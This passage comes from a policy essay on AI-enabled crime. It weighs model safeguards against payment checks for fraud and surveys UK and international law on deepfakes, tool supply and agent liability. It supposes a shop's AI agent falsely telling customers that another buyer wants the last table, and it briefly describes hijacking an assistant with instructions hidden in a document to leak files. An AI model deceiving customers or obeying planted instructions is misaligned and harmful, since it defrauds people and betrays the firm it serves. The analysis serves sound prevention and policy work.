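Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $67.9 billion a year in extra losses, about 14 per cent on top of their baseline, is harder to check. The FBI's lower figure of 4.3 per cent doesn't show that the estimate is too high, because the two measure different things. The FBI counts losses in which someone noticed AI, including many that would have happened without it, while the estimate covers only extra losses. The estimate also concerns a model like Mythos Preview, from April 2026, whereas the forum collections, the complaint figures and the British assessment describe crime up to the end of 2025 or, at the latest, January 2026. They can be used to test estimates for the AI of 2025, but not to show whether offenders have gained much more from the models released since.

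The complaint figures for 2026 will allow the first comparison between two years, but even a sharp rise in the AI-related share would not by itself show that offenders were using AI more, because victims are also getting better at recognising AI and more likely to suspect it. To check, the same investigators could take a random sample of complaints from each year and look for signs of AI in the messages, recordings and images that victims kept, whether or not the victims had mentioned it.

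## Placing safeguards where they reduce the most harm

Blocking offenders' access to AI ends a harm that depends on AI, but it only returns an AI-amplified crime to its level without AI. A safeguard at a step that every offender has to pass, such as getting a clerk to approve a payment, can reduce the crime below that level because it also stops offenders who never used AI.

The search for safeguards against an AI-dependent harm should start with the AI system. If AI only amplifies a crime, the search should start with the steps that offenders must complete with or without AI, and with whether anyone is in a position to guard them. Where the dependence on AI is only practical, the model may still be the best place to act if nobody guards a later step.

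### The two invented threats again

The invented fraud and the invented severe attack each cost $1 million a year without AI and $4.5 million with it. Suppose an AI company adds a safeguard to its model that returns half of the offenders to their baseline. Those offenders then cause half of $1 million, or $0.5 million, and the others still cause half of $4.5 million, or $2.25 million. The total is $2.75 million a year for either threat.

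For the fraud, a bank could instead introduce a payment check that stops 60 per cent of frauds, whether a person or AI wrote the emails. That leaves 40 per cent of $4.5 million, or $1.8 million.

| Safeguard | Fraud, yearly harm | Severe attack, yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Model safeguard that returns half of offenders to baseline | $2.75 million | $2.75 million |
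| Model safeguard that returns all offenders to baseline | $1 million | $1 million |
| Payment check that stops 60 per cent of frauds | $1.8 million | No equivalent |
| Payment check and the half-effective model safeguard | $1.1 million | No equivalent |

A perfect model safeguard still leaves $1 million of fraud, and a payment check that stopped more than 78 per cent of frauds would leave less. The savings from the two safeguards also overlap. The half-effective model safeguard saves $1.75 million alone, but only $0.7 million more once the payment check is in place. An analyst who added the savings from each safeguard alone would get $4.45 million and wrongly conclude that fraud had almost disappeared.

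The severe attack involves no clerk or bank that could stop it. AI raised the chance of success at the attack's hardest step, and once an offender is past that step, nobody may be able to intervene before the damage. In that case, safeguards belong on the model or on access to it. The half-effective safeguard would lengthen the average gap between successful attacks from 111 years to about 182, which is worth having, though police records could not confirm it.

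That conclusion holds only if there is no other check. If offenders needed something that a supplier could refuse to sell them, and refusals halved their chance of success, the yearly harm would fall to $2.25 million, which is less than the harm that remains with the model safeguard. Refusals would also hinder experts.

### What would reverse the ranking

In the fraud case, the model safeguard saves $3.5 million multiplied by the share of offenders it returns to baseline. The payment check saves $4.5 million multiplied by the share of frauds it stops. If the model safeguard returns 50 per cent of offenders to baseline, the check has to stop at least 39 per cent of frauds to save as much. If the check stops 60 per cent of frauds, the model safeguard has to return at least 77 per cent of offenders to baseline to match it.

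The model safeguard prevents a larger share of the fraud when AI contributes more, but the check still leaves less fraud. If AI had raised the fraud to $100 million instead of $4.5 million, the model safeguard would leave $50.5 million and the check $40 million. If AI had only doubled the fraud, to $2 million, the model safeguard would leave $1.5 million and the check $0.8 million.

Limited capacity is a more serious problem for the ranking, because a check that depends on people may not keep up with the volume of AI-enabled fraud. Suppose the bank's investigators can stop at most 200 frauds a year. Without AI there were 100, so they could have stopped them all. With AI there are 750, so 550 get through and cost $3.3 million, which is more than the $2.75 million in losses that remain with the model safeguard alone. Using both would cut the number of frauds to 425, of which 225 would get through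 and cost about $1.5 million. In this case the model safeguard helps mainly by bringing the number of frauds closer to what investigators can handle.

The calculation also assumes that the model safeguard stops typical offenders. If the safeguard mostly stops dabblers, who account for a fifth of the harm that AI added, $3.8 million in losses remains. The calculation further assumes that offenders who fail at the payment check give up. If more than about 35 per cent of the losses prevented by the check reappear in other fraud, and nothing similar happens with the model safeguard, the model safeguard prevents more loss overall.

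### Who controls each step of business email compromise

Crime scripts show which organisation would have to act. *Understanding eWhoring* (2019), a crime-script study of another online fraud, describes how researchers had earlier traced goods advertised by spam from the sending of the message to the processing of the payment, looking for countermeasures along the way. Cisco Talos takes much the same approach in its script for business email compromise but leaves out the banks.

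| Step | Who controls it | What they can do | Does it hinder offenders without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, research | AI provider | Look for repeated patterns of research on targets | No |
| 1 to 4, research | Anyone who sets up decoy organisations | Identify senders who write to them | Sometimes |
| 5, writing | AI provider | Detect or refuse fraudulent messages | No |
| 6, delivery | Email service | Limit bulk sending and block suspicious sources | Yes |
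| 7, decision to pay | The targeted organisation | Verify purchase orders, call the supplier, delay payment | Yes |
| 7 and afterwards | Banks | Check the payee's name, hold or freeze the money | Yes |

The AI provider has the hardest job. Cisco Talos points out that offenders' conversations with a language model leave traces, but that malicious requests are difficult to tell from ordinary business ones. Legitimate businesses also ask for polite emails telling customers to settle an invoice.

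The decoys are fictitious organisations with public profiles that an AI agent would find while looking for targets. Nobody has an honest reason to send them an urgent payment request, so email services can block anyone who does. The method works best against the high volume of messages that AI makes possible. If one target in 100 is a decoy, an offender who writes to 1,000 organisations will hit about ten, while one who picks 20 by hand has an 82 per cent chance of hitting none.

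Cisco Talos considers delivery the most effective point to disrupt the fraud, because email services can detect unusual account behaviour and large volumes of outgoing mail. That seems right for a campaign like the million invoice-scam emails that Microsoft found in August, but it is less convincing for false supplier invoices. In these cases, offenders often intercept emails or take over an email account, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. An email service has little to detect in a single message from the supplier's real account, but a clerk who phoned the supplier would still catch the fraud.

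Once a victim has paid, acting quickly matters. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 cases in 2025 involving $1.16 billion of attempted theft, and froze 58 per cent of it ($679 million). This is close to the 60 per cent in the invented example, but the team probably handles the cases that victims reported quickly, and the $1.16 billion is under 6 per cent of all losses reported to the bureau that year.

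A model safeguard can prevent only the business email compromise losses that AI is responsible for. FBI figures reported by iTnews link about 1 per cent of losses from this crime to AI. The true share is probably higher, but it would have to reach 60 per cent for even a perfect safeguard to match a payment check that stops 60 per cent of losses, and nothing in the record suggests a share near that.

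### Payment checks in Britain

Britain has tested checks at the payment step on a national scale through Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. Since October 2024, banks have also had to refund up to £85,000 per claim to most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which someone is tricked into sending money. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, so the firm that holds the offender's account now has a reason to check its customers.

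That incentive was badly needed. Plenitude Consulting reports that in the first half of 2024, before the rule, smaller firms received fraudulent payments at 41 times the rate of the 14 largest banking groups, measured by value. Even at a step every offender must pass, a check is only as effective as the weakest firm's controls, because offenders can move the money through that firm.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the refund rule, commissioned a review of it. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21 per cent lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

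The rule applied to every firm, so the evaluators had no comparison group. They infer that the rule helped from the fact that fraud fell most at the firms that previously had the most. This is some evidence, but firms with unusually bad figures in one year often improve anyway. On these numbers, the rule pays for itself only if it caused at least 60 to 77 per cent of the fall. Frontier Economics thinks its estimate is conservative, since online payments and AI would probably have increased fraud without the rule.

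UK Finance and the evaluation measure APP losses differently, so the 19 per cent rise that UK Finance reports for 2025, to £576.4 million, doesn't necessarily contradict the evaluation. According to the PSR, the evaluation dates a scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the claim and includes business and international payments. UK Finance replies that the evaluation must miss scams that victims take a long time to report, such as romance scams, in which the victim makes 9.7 payments on average. The evaluators accept that they can't judge the rule's effect on long-running scams. Their result is therefore decent evidence about quick frauds such as false invoices, but poor evidence about romance and investment scams.

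### Displacement to other frauds

Quick frauds, which a name check or a phone call can catch, have declined. UK Finance reports that losses to invoice and mandate scams, in which the victim pays a real bill into the wrong account, fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025. Losses to chief executive fraud fell by 53 per cent in 2025, to £5.6 million, though with only 197 cases a few large payments can swing the total. Chatbots became widely available during this period, and the fraud-detection company BioCatch says in a foreword to the same report that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62 per cent in 2025. Offenders seem to have tried harder but taken less money from these particular frauds.

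Other frauds grew, with losses to purchase, investment, romance and advance fee scams reaching £437 million in 2025, the highest on record. In these scams, the victim pays the intended account for something that turns out to be false, so name checks don't help, and people who trust the recipient tend to ignore warnings.

Criminologists call it displacement when offenders respond to a safeguard by changing their target, place or method. The British figures could reflect it. But according to UK Finance, losses to frauds that redirect a payment fell by about £81 million between 2020 and 2025, while losses to the others rose by about £237 million. Even if displacement accounted for the entire fall, it would explain only about a third of the rise. Some losses may also have moved somewhere the refund rule doesn't cover, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Frontier Economics regards this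 as possible but could not measure it.

When a safeguard pushes offenders into another kind of fraud, an analyst should subtract the resulting losses from the safeguard's benefit, but not assume that they cancel it. Offenders presumably chose the fraud that paid them best, so the replacement should usually earn them less. Safeguards on AI models also cause displacement, since an offender refused by one chatbot may try another.

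### Where the capability is new

When no later check exists, or none is adequate, the options are to limit who can use the capability, keep the model from acquiring it, or secure the AI system that offenders want to attack.

OpenAI at first only suspected that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, but by September it said that the model had. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. This gives defenders a head start, though its length depends on how soon someone else releases a comparable model without the same limits.

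In a more recent case, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted the discovery itself. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while separately testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models, including those used internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

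Withholding the methods delays attackers but can't remove the danger, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics and, as the statement says, another laboratory could find them. Replacing the vulnerable cryptography is the lasting remedy because it protects against attackers whatever tools they use. The two companies support the government's call to move faster to post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. They have moved their own migration up from several years away to the first half of 2027. The placement rule therefore applies even to a capability that looks entirely new, since the most important safeguard is outside the AI that found the weakness.

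Keeping a vulnerability secret makes sense only while people still rely on the affected system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so researchers could learn from them without offenders gaining a new target.

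#### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot restrict access later, so it has to decide beforehand what the model should be able to do. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed its models getting better at exploiting software flaws as training scaled up, although it had not set out to teach them this. It traced the skill to security material in the general data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

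Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the unfiltered version scored 90.5 per cent and the released one 81 per cent. The previous model, K3, had scored 33.3 per cent. Filtering therefore removed 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new model would have gained over K3, about a sixth. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model is still a far better tool for an offender than K3.

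The comparison with and without filtering is valuable because few developers publish one. Moonshot justifies the release by its marginal risk. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent, so K3.1 Pro added little to what open models could already do. This is a fair argument about one release, but the baseline rises as more capable open models come out, so the same argument could justify each later release.

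Filtering has worked better in biology. *Deep Ignorance* tested it on small language models:

- *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about biological threats before training, using less than 1 per cent of the total computing.
- The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.
- They could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the conversation.

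The subject probably explains part of the difference. A model can be a good general assistant without knowing much about pathogens, whereas finding a flaw in a program takes the same skills as fixing one. Timing may matter too, since Moonshot filtered the later stages of training, and the existing base model kept whatever it had already learned.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists expense, mistakes and damage to data quality as drawbacks of filtering, and notes that whether a text is harmful can depend on its context. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that discarding whole documents can remove a lot of good material, and studies filtering individual tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Developers can also combine filtering with restricted access. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein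 Language Models* (2026) describes a related technique that produces two models, one with the dangerous capability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

#### Securing AI systems in use

Safeguards against attacks on AI systems belong with whoever runs those systems. In the invented example of hijacked assistants, offenders cause $300,000 of harm a year. If every firm made its assistant get a person's approval before sending files outside the firm, and people caught four attempts in five, the harm would fall to $60,000. Firms could also keep confidential files out of the assistant's reach, so that a successful hijacking would expose less.

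By the earlier calculation, ending the hijackings would save only $200,000 a year, because some thieves would go back to bribing employees. The older safeguards are still needed to prevent thefts through bribery.

### Offenders who switch to open-weight models

Safeguards in commercial chatbots may look pointless if an offender can download a model that nobody supervises, and such models do offer real help. In the fraud evaluation described earlier, models stripped of their safety training gave usable material about four times as often as the average. Open models are also improving at hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of a joint test by the British and American government institutes. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American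 models. The agencies judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, its safeguards blocked none of this work.

The effect of switching models depends on how capable a model the offender needs. A fraudster who wants fluent emails loses almost nothing by using a weaker model, but someone attacking a well-defended network loses a lot. In the invented fraud, suppose 40 per cent of the offenders stopped by the model safeguard switch to an open model that helps them just as much. The remaining harm rises from $2.75 million to $3.45 million. If the open model gives them only half the benefit, it rises to $3.1 million. With the payment check, the remaining harm is still $1.8 million, because the check works the same way whichever model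 wrote the email.

The objection that offenders can switch to open models they run privately weakens the case for model safeguards against fraud, but doesn't defeat it, because many offenders never switch. Forum members mostly talked about misusing ordinary commercial products, and they complained that ways around the safeguards soon stopped working. Running a private model takes equipment and some skill, which the least capable offenders lack, and AI makes the most difference to them. These obstacles deter casual offenders but hardly affect determined ones. Even a little deterrence is worthwhile against rare, severe attacks, but the objection is also strongest there, because a single determined offender with a good enough open model could carry one out.

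### The burden on legitimate users

Every safeguard also obstructs some innocent people, and the number depends on how rare offenders are. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests for business emails, of which 1,000 come from fraudsters. A filter that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the rest will stop 900 fraudulent requests and 9,990 honest ones, or about eleven honest requests for each fraudulent one.

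The clerk's phone call is much less of a burden because it is needed only when a supplier's bank details change. A firm with 40 such changes a year would spend under seven hours on ten-minute calls. British payment checks have also been fairly tolerable. Frontier Economics found that they added friction in some cases, but it found limited evidence of material harm to consumers or businesses.

Hacking skills are the difficult case because defenders use them too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, in an August 2026 open letter, technology companies wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, but predicted more complicated attacks in the months ahead. Moonshot makes a similar point about old software that rarely gets a security review. Giving trusted users access helps large security teams, but a volunteer who looks after a charity's website is unlikely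 to qualify, and small organisations are the ones that cheaper attacks put at risk.

How much a safeguard can reasonably burden honest users depends on how much harm each blocked request prevents. In the invented fraud example, an email written with AI causes an expected loss of $180 (a 3 per cent chance of $6,000). In the severe attack example, denying one offender AI help cuts the expected harm of an attempt from $225,000 to $50,000. That reduction of $175,000 is nearly a thousand times the expected loss from the email, so a company could justify refusing far more honest requests to stop one such offender than to stop one fraudulent email.

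## Deciding whether the law needs a new offence

A criminal offence can also burden innocent people, and it is harder to adjust than a chatbot's filter because lawmakers usually have to pass another law to correct it. Before creating one, they should therefore check whether an existing offence already covers the conduct, whatever tool the offender used. If none does, they have to decide whether the harm is serious enough to punish. They can then consider whether to punish people who prepare for the offence or supply the tools for it.

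It would be convenient if existing offences always covered AI-amplified crimes and AI-dependent harms always needed new ones, but this often isn't so.

### Where existing offences are enough

The UK's Fraud Act 2006 needs no change to deal with AI. A person commits fraud by false representation if they dishonestly say something they know is, or might be, untrue or misleading, and intend to gain by it or cause someone a loss. It makes no difference whether the fraudster or a chatbot wrote a fake supplier email. The fraudster commits the offence by making the false statement, even if the clerk who receives the email ignores it. The Act also punishes people who make or supply articles for use in fraud, including computer programs, so someone who sells a chatbot built for fraud, knowing its purpose, is already committing an offence.

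The older English deception offences required someone to deceive a human mind, so a person who lied to a machine could escape them. Parliament solved this in the Fraud Act 2006 by describing the wrong more generally, so that a false statement counts even if a system receives and answers it without human involvement. A fraudster who lies to a firm's AI payments agent therefore commits the same offence as one who lies to its clerk.

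Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025), in *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes*, reach a similar conclusion for Europe. Cyberattacks and fraud are generally crimes whatever means the offender uses. They find gaps in the law on conduct such as spreading deepfakes or manipulating people into giving something away, which European countries seldom treat as offences in themselves.

An existing offence may cover even a harm that depends on AI. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make a computer perform a function in order to get access to data that one knows one has no right to see. An outsider seems to commit this offence by hiding instructions in a document so that a firm's AI assistant will send out confidential files. A defendant might argue that the firm had set up the assistant to read whatever arrived, but the firm never agreed to hand over its files.

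Some other AI-dependent harms fall outside the criminal law. The Twitter users who taught the chatbot Tay to repeat racist language probably committed no offence. In most cases, someone who published false praise for a product, hoping chatbots would repeat it, probably wouldn't commit one either, though consumer law might apply. A general offence of misleading a machine would be very hard to write without also covering satire, honest mistakes and ordinary advertising. The people who run a model can often limit the damage by choosing more carefully what it learns from.

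### Making a fake image

Fabricated sexual images needed a new offence, although people could make them before AI. The Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* explains that the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence in England and Wales to share, or threaten to share, such an image of someone without their consent, but not to make one. This followed advice from the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the government, and was based on the view that the harm came from the image's publication, or the fear of it, not from its existence.

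That reasoning was more persuasive when few people could make a convincing fake. Now a pupil can make pictures of half a class in an evening and keep them on a phone, where a friend may find and copy them. But an offence of making an image covers conduct that may stay entirely private, and police will often discover it only by searching someone's device.

Parliament went against the Law Commission's advice. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to intentionally create a fabricated intimate image of another adult without their consent, unless the creator reasonably believes they consent. The image must look like a photograph or film, but it can be made by any method, including ordinary photo-editing software. A companion offence covers requesting such an image, so a customer in England who ordered one from the forum seller who charged $1 a picture would now be breaking the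 law. The charity SWGfL reported that Scotland and Northern Ireland did not yet have an equivalent but were considering one.

### The dispute over Grok

Parliament had passed these offences by the summer of 2025, but they were not yet in force when a dispute broke out over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the new year, users of the social network X found they could reply to a photograph of a woman and ask Grok to undress her or put her in a bikini. Grok posted the resulting images publicly. Some of the people in them appeared to be children.

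Anyone with an account could do this without any skill, by typing a sentence beneath the victim's own picture, where her friends and colleagues might see the result. By contrast, buyers of DeepNude in 2019 had to find and pay for an app, and people who use adapted open-weight models have to obtain one and get it working.

Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, and he accused governments of looking for an excuse for censorship. Critics answered that the company had built the feature and kept it running. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and later said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission opened its own later that month.

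Both sides had a point, because punishing users does not excuse the company. The case also exposed weaknesses in the existing offence of sharing a fabricated intimate image. The chatbot posted the picture, so it was less obvious who had shared it, and the legal definition of an intimate image may not have covered a picture of someone in a bikini.

The government signed regulations on 15 January that brought the new offences into force on 6 February. A minister quoted in the IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* said that the government had accelerated the ban, but the offence still took effect more than seven months after Parliament had passed it. X could restrict the feature within days. A new offence can deter people and allow courts to punish offenders, but it is a slow way to stop a tool that is producing thousands of images.

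### Punishing people who supply the tools

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, also punishes people who supply the means of making such images. One offence, in force since 29 June, covers anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a tool for fabricating intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. Another section covers generators of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum of five years. It also makes possessing such a generator an offence, while possessing a tool for fabricating intimate images of adults is not.

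Neither offence mentions AI, although people usually describe both as AI laws. Both apply to a "thing", which includes a program, electronic information or a service. Most comparable laws elsewhere also do not depend on AI alone.

| Law | Conduct punished | Does the wording mention AI? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, fabricated intimate images of adults | Making or requesting one | No | In force since 6 February 2026 |
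| England and Wales, tools for making such images | Making, adapting or supplying | No | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| UK, generators of child sexual abuse images | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying | No | Not yet in force in late August 2026 |
| US, Take It Down Act | Publishing an intimate image, real or fabricated, or threatening to | Yes, among other technical means | In force since May 2025 |
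| EU, 2024 directive on violence against women | Making a fabricated sexual image and then publishing it, or threatening to in order to coerce someone | No | Member states have until June 2027 to comply |
| Italy, 2025 AI law | Spreading deceptive images, video or voices that cause unjust harm | Yes, AI only | In force since October 2025 |

The American and EU laws in the table still apply only if an offender publishes the image or threatens to. The US law also requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the British government's summary of its Act lists a similar 48-hour duty. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to extend the AI Act's bans to AI tools for making such images.

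Supply offences are attractive because one person who adapts a model can equip thousands of others. They also let police act before anyone has made an image, which matters because someone who runs the tool privately may leave nothing for police to find. For child abuse images, the supply of tools was the only gap left in UK law. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material*, from a British legal centre for young people, explains that the law already punished making, possessing and distributing such images, including those made with AI.

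Ordinary software is difficult to exclude because photo editors and general image models can also help someone fabricate a nude picture. The offence for adult images depends on whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier was offering the tool for that use. Suppliers also have a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown.

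A website that advertises that it can undress people in photographs would clearly fail this test. A company that blocks such requests and fixes the failures it hears about should pass. The hard case is a general chatbot whose owner knows about the misuse and leaves the feature running, as critics accused X of doing. For open-weight models, courts may have to decide whether "all reasonable steps" includes removing the model's ability to make these images before release. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), ten pages of guidance for police, came out only in October.

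The offence for child abuse images applies to a tool "made or adapted" for creating them. This would normally exclude a general image model but cover a version that someone had adapted for the purpose. The approach is close to what Kapoor and colleagues recommended in 2024, when they thought it more feasible to act against adapted models than to recall general ones. Because possession is an offence, people who test models for this ability also need protection, and the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a defence for authorised testing.

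European cybercrime law sets a higher bar for punishing suppliers. As Fiorinelli and Zucca explain, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention and a 2013 EU directive require countries to punish people who intentionally supply a program designed or adapted primarily for cybercrime. Neither would cover an AI tool with many honest uses. That limit makes sense for hacking tools, because defenders use them too. A ban on software sold for making fake nude images of strangers would probably affect far fewer honest uses.

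### How the UN convention treats AI

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, takes much the same approach as the Fraud Act. Countries that join it agree to criminalise certain conduct, and it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it. *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI* (Marotta and Madnick, 2025) describes the convention's wording as technology-neutral, meaning that it avoids naming particular technologies so that it still applies as they change.

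They tested this by comparing the convention's articles with more than 70 incidents from 2023 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. Fraud using a cloned voice fits the article on theft and fraud through computer systems. Breaking into a model's training data fits the one on illegal access, and manipulating a model may count as interfering with a system. Scams using deepfakes and other synthetic media were the largest group, at 33 per cent, followed by other AI impersonation and fraud at 18 per cent. Most of the incidents were therefore new ways of committing offences that the convention already lists.

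Their ratings of the convention's effectiveness are less useful. Each type of incident got up to three points each for how common it was, how well the convention covered it, how many countries it involved and how complex it was. A high total meant that the convention was rated effective. Deepfake scams and phishing both got two points for coverage, but the convention was rated "highly effective" against deepfake scams, with ten points, and only "moderately effective" against phishing, with six. Deepfake scams scored higher only because they were more common and more complex, and neither is a reason to think that a treaty deals with them well.

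The coverage scores are more informative on their own. Child sexual abuse material scored highest, and harmful chatbot answers, such as encouragement to self-harm, scored lowest. But a chatbot that gives dangerous advice is usually a faulty product, not a criminal's tool, and the same is true of the facial recognition systems whose errors led to the wrongful arrests in the sample. These two groups make up 18 per cent of the incidents, and a cybercrime treaty that leaves them out does not necessarily have a gap.

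The convention has other gaps, which a broad mapping can miss. Marotta and Madnick suggest that its article on sharing intimate images could extend to deepfakes. However, the article defines an intimate image as a recording that was private when made, and a fabricated picture doesn't record anything. The convention also lets countries limit its article on child abuse material to images of real children. Its article on criminal tools covers only tools meant for offences such as hacking, so it excludes software for fabricating nude pictures. Countries can still go further in their own laws, as the UK has.

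### Heavier sentences for using AI

Another option is to keep the old offence and punish it more severely when the offender used AI. In March 2024 Lisa Monaco, then the US Deputy Attorney General, announced that prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where deliberate misuse of AI made a white-collar crime significantly more serious. Italy's 2025 law lets judges increase the sentence for any offence if AI served as a deceitful means of committing it, hindered the victim's or the authorities' defence, or made the consequences worse.

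The argument for heavier penalties when an offender uses AI is that it can increase the harm in ways the basic offence does not reflect. A fraudster who uses AI to run thousands of conversations at once puts far more people at risk than one who phones victims individually. Fiorinelli and Zucca add that Italian law already imposes heavier penalties for many offences committed with computers, so the new rule extends a familiar principle.

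When sentencing, courts can already take account of the number of victims, the money lost and the amount of planning. Suppose two fraudsters each take £50,000 from ten people, and one of them used a chatbot to correct the spelling. That fraudster's victims are no worse off, so adding a year for the chatbot would punish the fraudster only for using a particular tool. If the chatbot had helped the fraudster defraud a hundred people, a judge could pass a longer sentence for the extra victims without mentioning AI. Adding more for the AI itself would risk counting the same harm twice.

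The use of AI would also be hard to prove. Victims seldom know whether AI wrote a message, so the extra penalty would fall mainly on offenders who kept their chat records. It would also lose its meaning as AI becomes an ordinary part of office software, since nearly every fraud would then qualify.

Italy's general rule avoids most of these problems because it requires one of the three aggravating effects as well as the use of AI. Its special rules for market manipulation and some other offences do this less well because, as Fiorinelli and Zucca describe the bill, they applied whenever the offender used AI. A better rule would state the harm directly, for example by increasing sentences for automated contact with large numbers of victims.

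### When an agent acts without instruction

The discussion so far assumes that the offender intended the crime. Marotta and Madnick argue that this assumption fails for AI systems that act with some independence, because articles on fraud and illegal access presuppose a person whose intent a court can establish. They want the UN convention to have annexes or guidance on how to apply concepts such as intent to AI.

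Suppose a shop tells an AI agent to sell more furniture, and the agent starts falsely telling customers that another buyer is about to take the last table. The owner never asked for this and doesn't know about it, so the owner lacks the dishonesty that fraud requires. A human employee who told the same lie would be guilty, but there is no useful way to prosecute the agent, because it has no money or liberty of its own to lose.

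This gap is real but narrower than it looks. An owner who reads the complaints and leaves the agent running because sales are up is acting dishonestly. Some offences require only recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and some consumer protection offences do not require dishonesty at all. Customers may also be able to sue. The remaining gap concerns owners who were careless but not dishonest. A duty to supervise agents, with penalties for neglecting it, would deal with those owners more directly than a new offence that a machine could commit.

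Responsibility could also fall on the company that provides the model. Fiorinelli and Zucca doubt that most EU countries could treat a provider as an accomplice, because it offers everyone the same service and cannot foresee what each user will do. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, by contrast, make providers responsible as producers of the content. Providers must stop illegal output when they discover it, act against users who break the law, and report to the authorities. This gives them a strong reason to prevent misuse, but it also makes them police their users and encourages them to refuse anything doubtful. The British defence of reasonable steps falls between these approaches, since a provider can avoid punishment by taking precautions but not merely by being ignorant.

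### Which officers get the case

Even a well-written offence achieves little if the police assigned to it lack the skills to investigate it. Lusthaus describes how some policy circles have come to see hacking and malware as the "true" cybercrimes, although fraud is far more common. Where cybercrime units take only cyber-dependent cases, the most common offences may therefore go to the investigators with the least technical skill.

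AI makes this division a bigger problem. In a fraud that uses a cloned voice, someone has to work out which service produced the voice, ask the company for its records before it deletes them, and trace the account that placed the call. A fraud team may know how to follow the money but not how to do any of this. Fraud is still the correct charge, but it is a poor guide to who should investigate.

The Alan Turing Institute's 2025 proposal for an AI Crime Taskforce could help or repeat the mistake. According to Lancaster University, the taskforce would collect data from all British police forces on how criminal groups use AI, work with industry to make AI harder for those groups to adopt, and speed up police use of AI. Developers and government would also use police intelligence to inform their tests of AI models. Collecting data from every force is especially valuable, because a single force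 sees too few cases to notice a pattern.

The taskforce would sit inside the National Cyber Crime Unit, which has the technical skill. But if it keeps cases to itself, it will either take on far more fraud than it can handle or pick the technically interesting cases and leave the rest. It would do better to lend specialists to other teams and share what they learn. A detective with a cloned-voice case could then keep the case and ask for help with the recording and the call records. The National Crime Agency also contains the National Economic Crime Centre, which coordinates work against fraud, so the taskforce could draw staff from both units.
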